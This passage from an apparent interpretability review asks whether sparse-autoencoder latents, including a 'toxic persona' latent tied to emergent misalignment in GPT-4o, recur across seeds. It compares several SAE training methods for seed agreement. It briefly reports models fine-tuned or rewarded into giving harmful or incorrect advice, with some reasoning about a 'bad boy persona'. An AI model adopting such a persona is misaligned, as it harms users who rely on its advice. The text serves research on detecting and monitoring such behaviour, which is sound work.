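A latent can help reconstruct activations even if the model doesn't use the latent's whole direction. If activations vary along a direction that later layers ignore, the SAE is still trained to reconstruct that variation, and a persona latent can include some of that direction. Successful steering shows only that some part of the latent's direction affects the output.

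Editing with many latents at once is weaker evidence still. In one test by Korznikov and colleagues, an algorithm learned which latents to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. An ordinary SAE scored about 0.72 to 0.74 on such edits. The score was 0.57 to 0.62 with frozen random decoder directions and up to 0.78 with restricted ones. The algorithm could choose among tens of thousands of latents, so a combination could succeed even if none of them matched a feature. Steering with a single persona latent doesn't involve such a combination.

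### What steering shows about latent #10

Wang and colleagues' evidence for the toxic persona latent is stronger than a single successful steering test, because subtracting its direction reduced misalignment in models that had become misaligned through training rather than steering. Different latents also caused different kinds of bad behaviour, which general damage to the model would not explain.

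The same comparison is evidence against latent #10 being the whole mechanism, because no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the one produced by steering with any single latent.

The reasoning that some models write out before answering also provides evidence for misaligned personas. Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of one such model, OpenAI's o3-mini, for giving incorrect advice. In their reasoning, these versions referred to alternative characters, such as a "bad boy persona", more often than the original model or versions rewarded for correct advice did. This supports the idea that the models adopt characters, but it doesn't connect those characters to the direction of latent #10 in GPT-4o.

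Steering also can't show whether #10 is one of the model's own variables or a blend. Suppose its direction were $0.8u + 0.6w$, where $u$ stands for malice and $w$ is a perpendicular direction for theatrical speech. Steering with #10 would still push the model towards malice 80% as strongly as steering with $u$ itself, and the theatrical part could make the answers sound like a comic villain's. Telling the two possibilities apart requires comparing #10 with other directions, and each comparison addresses a different alternative.

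| Direction to compare with the persona latent | Alternative it tests |
|---|---|
| Random, of the same length | Any push of that size causes misalignment |
| Random, but varying as real activations do | Any push along common directions of variation causes it |
| Other latents from the same shortlist | Most latents that rise after fine-tuning would do the same |
| A latent or probe for hostile language without a character | The effect comes from tone |
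| The persona latent with one suspected part removed, and that part alone | One part of a blend causes the whole effect |
| The best latent from an SAE with a frozen random decoder, after the same search | Searching through enough directions would find one anyway |

Vetter and colleagues' control with randomly chosen latents from their shortlists covers the third row for open-weight models. The test in the first row is easy to pass, since a random direction has almost no overlap with any trait. The fifth is probably the most informative about whether a persona latent is a single feature. In the example, subtracting the component along $u$ would leave only theatrical speech, which should produce no misalignment. If misalignment required both parts, the case for a combined persona variable would be stronger.

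### Ablating matched latents from different seeds

Unlike steering, ablation depends on when a latent fires as well as on its direction. Li compares the effects of ablating matched latents from different seeds in the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP, so the comparison tests both firing and direction.

A pair passes if the two effects differ by at most half the size of the first effect, which is a relative squared error of 0.25. A match that changes the output in the same direction but half as much just passes. A match that changes it by the same amount in a perpendicular direction has an error of 2 and fails.

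The pass rate was 12% for layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% for layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% for layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size, with 2,560 pairs tested in each setting. None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches. When the SAEs were trained on random data with the same overall correlations as the real activations, one of 2,560 pairs passed in one setting and none passed in the other.

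Much of the difference between settings comes from how many latents had a close match. Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7. Among all pairs above that threshold, 59%, 79% and 89% passed in the three settings. The usual matching rule therefore finds good candidates, but at layer 6 of DINOv2 about four in ten of them had a different effect.

The same latents tended to pass in every SAE. If each pair at DINOv2 layer 6 had passed independently at the 12% rate, none of the 640 sampled latents would be expected to pass in all four other SAEs, but 50 did. Whether an ablation carries over seems to depend largely on the latent, much as recurrence did in GPT-2.

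Li also tested whether several latents in the second SAE could jointly replace one that had no close match. A weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents reproduced the original ablation for at most 11 such pairs in any setting, out of between 544 and 2,048. A shared subspace is therefore limited evidence that one group of latents can replace another. Two groups can span the same subspace but fire on different inputs, so that no fixed combination of one group has the effect of a latent in the other.

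Comparing what the two latents add at the SAE's layer predicted most results without running the rest of the model. However, one pair agreed well at that layer (error 0.178) but disagreed at the output (error 0.451), and the disagreement persisted on new images. Later layers can magnify a small difference, so a persona latent that closely matches its counterpart could still affect the model's answers differently.

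These results do not establish a pass rate for language models. Li's SAEs used an L1 penalty, had 3,072 or 6,144 latents, and were trained on 4,000 images. The rate also varied almost sixfold between settings, so there is little basis for predicting it elsewhere. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a benchmark, under review in 2026, that also uses ablation and substitution to evaluate matches across seeds.

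### An ablation test for persona latents

Researchers could run Li's test on a persona latent by retraining the SAE, finding the latent's match, and ablating each in turn. A toxic persona latent may hardly fire on ordinary prompts, so ablating it there would not show whether it matters. Using a misaligned fine-tuned model, or prompts that ask for a villain, would make it fire more. The controls would be shuffled matches among latents that fire about as often, and an SAE with random decoder directions.

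The comparison should cover individual answers as well as the overall rate of misalignment. If a model gives 40 misaligned answers out of 100 and ablating either latent reduces the number to 20, the two latents appear equivalent, but one ablation might have corrected the medical answers and the other the financial ones. Comparing how each ablation changes the logits on the same text, prompt by prompt, would reveal the difference.

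## Training methods that make dictionaries agree

Several groups have changed how SAEs are trained so that runs from different seeds agree more often. Most of their methods restrict which dictionaries training can return, and one selects latents after training. The experiments below used image models or small language models and measured latents in general. None tracked a persona latent across runs, so their implications for personas are inferences.

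### Ranking the latents

An ordinary SAE reconstructs activations with its whole dictionary, and the order of the latents makes no difference. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, must also reconstruct them using only the first part of the dictionary, at several cut-off points. The earliest latents therefore have to capture whatever reduces the error most. Wang, Quach and colleagues extended this idea in their ordered SAE, which treats every position as a possible cut-off. If $\hat{x}_\ell$ is the reconstruction from the first $\ell$ latents and $p(\ell)$ is the weight given to that cut-off, the loss is

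$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_\ell \rVert_2^2 .$$

On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 latents, two ordered SAEs placed matching latents in similar positions, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. Their directions agreed better than those of Matryoshka SAEs over the first 1,024 latents, but worse over the whole dictionary. Their reconstruction was also slightly worse, so the comparison used checkpoints with similar losses.

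Nesting alone doesn't seem to make dictionaries agree more. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained Matryoshka and TopK SAEs under matched conditions on Pythia-160M and GPT-2, and the Matryoshka SAEs agreed less than the TopK SAEs on both models. A consistent order also does little to help researchers find a persona latent again, because they match latents by direction. A persona that rarely appears in the training text would probably rank low, in the part of the dictionary where ordered SAEs agree least.

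### Constraining the weights

Other methods act on the encoder and decoder weights. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require each latent's encoder row $w$ and decoder direction $d$ to satisfy $w \cdot d = 1$. To see why, suppose a single latent reconstructs an activation exactly, with no offsets. Then $x = (w \cdot x)\,d$, so $x$ is some multiple $\alpha d$ of the decoder direction. Substituting $\alpha d$ for $x$ gives $\alpha d = \alpha (w \cdot d)\,d$, which holds only if $w \cdot d = 1$. Training adjusts a free vector $a$ and computes the encoder row from it:

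$$w = a + \frac{1 - a \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d .$$

Brzozowski and Chung tested this on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. The aligned SAEs had almost no dead latents, compared with about 20% in the smallest standard SAEs. Reconstruction also improved, and in the largest Gemma dictionaries the directions agreed better across seeds throughout training. They also tested whether removing latents could stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting a profession. Aligned SAEs did better than standard ones on Pythia. On Gemma they did slightly worse with up to about 110 active latents and better with more.

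Part of the gain in agreement could come from having fewer dead latents. If 80% of latents have an average similarity of 0.8 across runs and the dead 20% have 0.2, the overall average is 0.68. Raising the dead latents to 0.8 would bring the overall average to 0.8 without improving any latent that already worked.

The product $w \cdot d$ can also help check an existing SAE. In one Pythia SAE, it correlated at 0.65 with how closely each latent matched one in a larger, separately trained SAE. Anyone with the weights can calculate it for a persona latent without retraining. A value near zero would be a warning that the latent may not recur in other SAEs, although a value near 1 would not show that it does.

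Weight regularisation adds a penalty on the size of the weights themselves:

$$\lambda_w\big(\lVert W_{\mathrm{enc}} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec}} \rVert^2\big).$$

If every decoder direction has length 1, the weight penalty can shrink only the encoder, and latents that contribute too little to reconstruction collapse to zero. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* applies this method to TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-70M. Among surviving latents, the share that met Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%.

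However, the penalty killed about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 in the SAE with 40 active per token. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600. The paper suggests that most of the benefit may come from a smaller effective dictionary, but it does not compare the result with an ordinary SAE of that size.

Steering also succeeded more often, in 13% of trials instead of 6%. But these figures cover only latents with a usable explanation, and 115 of the 300 sampled from the regularised SAE had none. If those latents count as failures, the success rate is 8%, and the difference from 6% could easily be due to chance. The larger concern for persona research is that the penalty could eliminate latents for rare characters, because they do little to reduce the average error.

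### Keeping the latents that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues improved agreement without changing the loss. They pooled the decoder directions from several GPT-2 SAEs, discarding any direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to one already in the pool. They then counted how many of the SAEs contained each remaining direction. They used the 16,384 directions that recurred most often as the starting dictionary for a new SAE, which they trained for about 2 million more tokens.

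The new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as a standard one and had fewer unstable latents. A modest number of source SAEs was enough. Results on other tests were mixed:

| Test | Standard SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying text with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Explanation score | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading cue | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Removing one concept without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

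The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to obtain one. The extra training also moved some latents towards directions that recur less often, so reconstruction and agreement did not always improve together. The team also tried giving more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little. This reduced instability too, but made reconstruction much worse.

Pooling helps persona research by recording how often each direction appeared in independent runs, but it could drop a persona latent that appears in only a minority of them. The 0.7 rule also applies to latents from the same SAE, so it would reduce two of GPT-4o's sarcasm latents to one if their similarity reached 0.7.

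### Optimising each code directly

An encoder's errors can also affect the dictionary, because training updates each direction using the strengths the encoder assigns. Choi and colleagues therefore removed the encoder. For each activation, their method searches for the code that minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad z \ge 0,$$

where $D$ is the current dictionary and $x$ is the activation after subtracting the learned offset. This takes 30 steps. The method then recalculates the strengths of the selected latents without the L1 penalty, which would otherwise make them too small, and updates the dictionary. A separate penalty pushes apart latents that fire together and have very similar directions.

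On synthetic data with known features, the method recovered the true directions and codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings. TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.98 to the true directions with 3,072 equally frequent features, but only 0.18 with 12,288. Optimising the codes after training barely helped when the dictionary was this poor. That may partly explain why Nelson and colleagues found no improvement in agreement on Pythia-160M when they made a similar change to their trained SAEs.

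The results on language models were less dramatic. In the table, direction agreement is the average similarity of matched decoder directions, and code agreement is the average correlation between the strengths of matched latents. Both are averages over three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. The times are in microseconds per token for Pythia-160M with 12,288 latents.

| Method | Pythia: directions | Pythia: codes | GPT-2: directions | GPT-2: codes | Training time | Time to encode |
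|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.37 |
| Matryoshka | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 2.02 | 0.24 |
| Direct sparse coding | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 10.45 | 8.22 |

Direct sparse coding took about 10 times as long as TopK to train and 22 times as long to encode a token. The slower encoding matters more for a persona monitor that has to check every token. Reconstruction was similar, but classifiers that used five latents were slightly less accurate on Pythia (0.78 versus 0.80).

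The improvement over TopK may be somewhat overstated, because Choi and colleagues chose their method's L1 penalty partly by how well its runs agreed, whereas the target sparsity fixed the corresponding setting for TopK. On Pythia, their method also had almost no advantage over the best of the six alternatives on each measure, with directions that agreed 0.8% less and codes that agreed 1.1% more.

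Even when dictionaries agreed across seeds, their latents depended on dictionary size. Between 45% and 55% of the recurring latents in Choi and colleagues' smallest dictionaries had at least two counterparts in the largest, which also had more active latents. On Pythia, one latent for plants corresponded to several for species, crops and flowers. A persona latent could therefore recur across seeds at one size and still split into several at a larger one.

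### Tying directions to the data

Archetypal SAEs restrict where the decoder directions can lie. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. To make this practical for large datasets, the method first groups the activations into clusters and uses the cluster centres $c_j$ in place of individual activations:

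$$d_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,c_j + \Lambda_i, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1, \quad \lVert \Lambda_i \rVert \le \delta .$$

The correction $\Lambda_i$ lets a direction move a limited distance away from the average. Fel and colleagues tested the method on image models and reported more stable dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction with the method on text activations. Choi and colleagues left it out of their comparison because their results with it were not steady enough.

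Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the reported stability came from the starting point. Every run began with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, so the dictionaries were identical before training. To separate the effect of the shared starting point from that of the constraint, they trained pairs of SAEs on DINOv2 and Pythia-160M. Distance is 1 minus the average similarity of matched directions, so lower values mean more agreement. Reconstruction is the share of variance explained.

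| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: reconstruction | Pythia: distance | Pythia: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Standard, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The standard SAEs with a shared start agreed with each other more than the archetypal ones did, and they reconstructed activations better. Runs of each kind started at a distance of zero from one another, so the runs with the archetypal constraint drifted further apart during training.

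In a longer experiment on Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung also gave archetypal SAEs different random starts and measured the distance from each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other run. This distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for standard TopK SAEs, so the constraint slowed convergence. These experiments covered one class of images and one layer of one language model, with no search over settings, so the constraint might still help elsewhere.

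Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with the similarity measure. Activations often share a large average component, which makes all the cluster centres point in a similar direction. Suppose two centres are $\mu + u$ and $\mu + v$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1, $\mu$ has length $m$, and all three are perpendicular. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2 + 1},$$

which is 0.36 when $m = 0.75$, even though the parts that distinguish them have nothing in common. The average similarity between Pythia's cluster centres was also 0.36, and it fell to 0.002 once Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues' paper describes a step that would remove this offset, but their public code does not include it. The distances in the table come from centred activations, so this problem does not affect them.

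### Whether forced agreement is evidence of truth

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish between stability, where two runs agree at the end, and stabilisation, where runs that start far apart move closer together during training. Only stabilisation shows that the agreement came from something other than the starting point. For example, when Wang, Quach and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs with the same seed on different text collections, direction agreement reached 0.8, but they suspect this is partly because the later latents hardly moved from their starting values.

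Making dictionaries agree across seeds is not enough to show that they are true. In the earlier example where every villain is a character, an L1 penalty favours a combined direction with any seed, even though separate "character" and "villain" directions fit equally well.

A nested loss favours the separate directions. On a villain token, using only the first latent leaves a squared error of 1 if that latent captures the character part. In the dictionary with the combined direction, the "character" latent is inactive on that token, so the error is 2. Runs with the same loss could agree perfectly with one another, but the two losses would still produce different dictionaries from the same activations.

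The nested loss also may not recover the separate directions exactly. Suppose a character speaks on 25% of tokens, a fifth of those characters are villains, and the loss gives equal weight to the first latent alone and to both latents together. With nonnegative strengths, the loss is lowest when the "character" direction tilts about 7 degrees towards "villain". This is the hedging effect seen in small dictionaries, and it occurs here because the start of a nested dictionary is itself a small dictionary. Every run that reached the optimum would share this error.

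Choi and colleagues found some evidence that agreement can indicate accuracy. Across their synthetic tests, agreement between seeds correlated with recovery of the true features (0.90 for directions and 0.99 for codes). But the features in these tests occurred independently and had random directions, so the data lacked the ambiguity in the villain example. In data that allow several decompositions, agreement could rise without any gain in accuracy.

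Defects in a dictionary can also raise the agreement score. When Choi and colleagues removed the penalty on similar latents, agreement on Pythia rose from 0.81 to 0.84, but about a quarter of the 12,288 latents were near-duplicates. Removing duplicates brought the score down to as low as 0.79. High agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many latents are dead or duplicates.

### Agreement as a convention

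A dictionary can be useful even if it is one of several valid choices. Longitude depends on an arbitrary zero line, but a shared line lets people compare positions. Wang, Quach and colleagues similarly argue that ordering selects a "canonical basis" and makes results easier to compare across runs. They acknowledge that a badly chosen order could suppress equally valid alternatives.

Researchers who only need a common reference can all use the same published SAE, without a special training method. A reproducible method becomes more useful when the language model changes and the SAE has to be retrained. Even then, starting from the previous dictionary may be enough. In Brzozowski and Chung's Pythia experiment, giving the runs a shared starting point reduced the distance between them from 0.200 to 0.112 and lowered explained variance only from 0.937 to 0.914. Such agreement could help a team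 track a persona latent across model updates, but it wouldn't be evidence that the latents are real.

Pooling has the clearest advantage for investigating whether a persona latent is real, because it measures how often latents recur before selecting those that do. Direct sparse coding is worth considering for a small model if the extra computation is feasible. Aligned training needs less computation and improved reconstruction in its tests, but the evidence that it improves agreement comes from fewer experiments. Strong weight regularisation is riskier for finding rare characters.

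Comparing training methods with opposite biases, one toward absorption and one against it, would be more informative than adding seeds to one method. A researcher could train some SAEs with an L1 penalty and others with a nested loss, using the same activations and independent initializations, then run the same persona search on each. If the toxic persona direction appeared in both groups, it would be less likely to result from either bias. The matched latents would also have to pass Li's ablation test.
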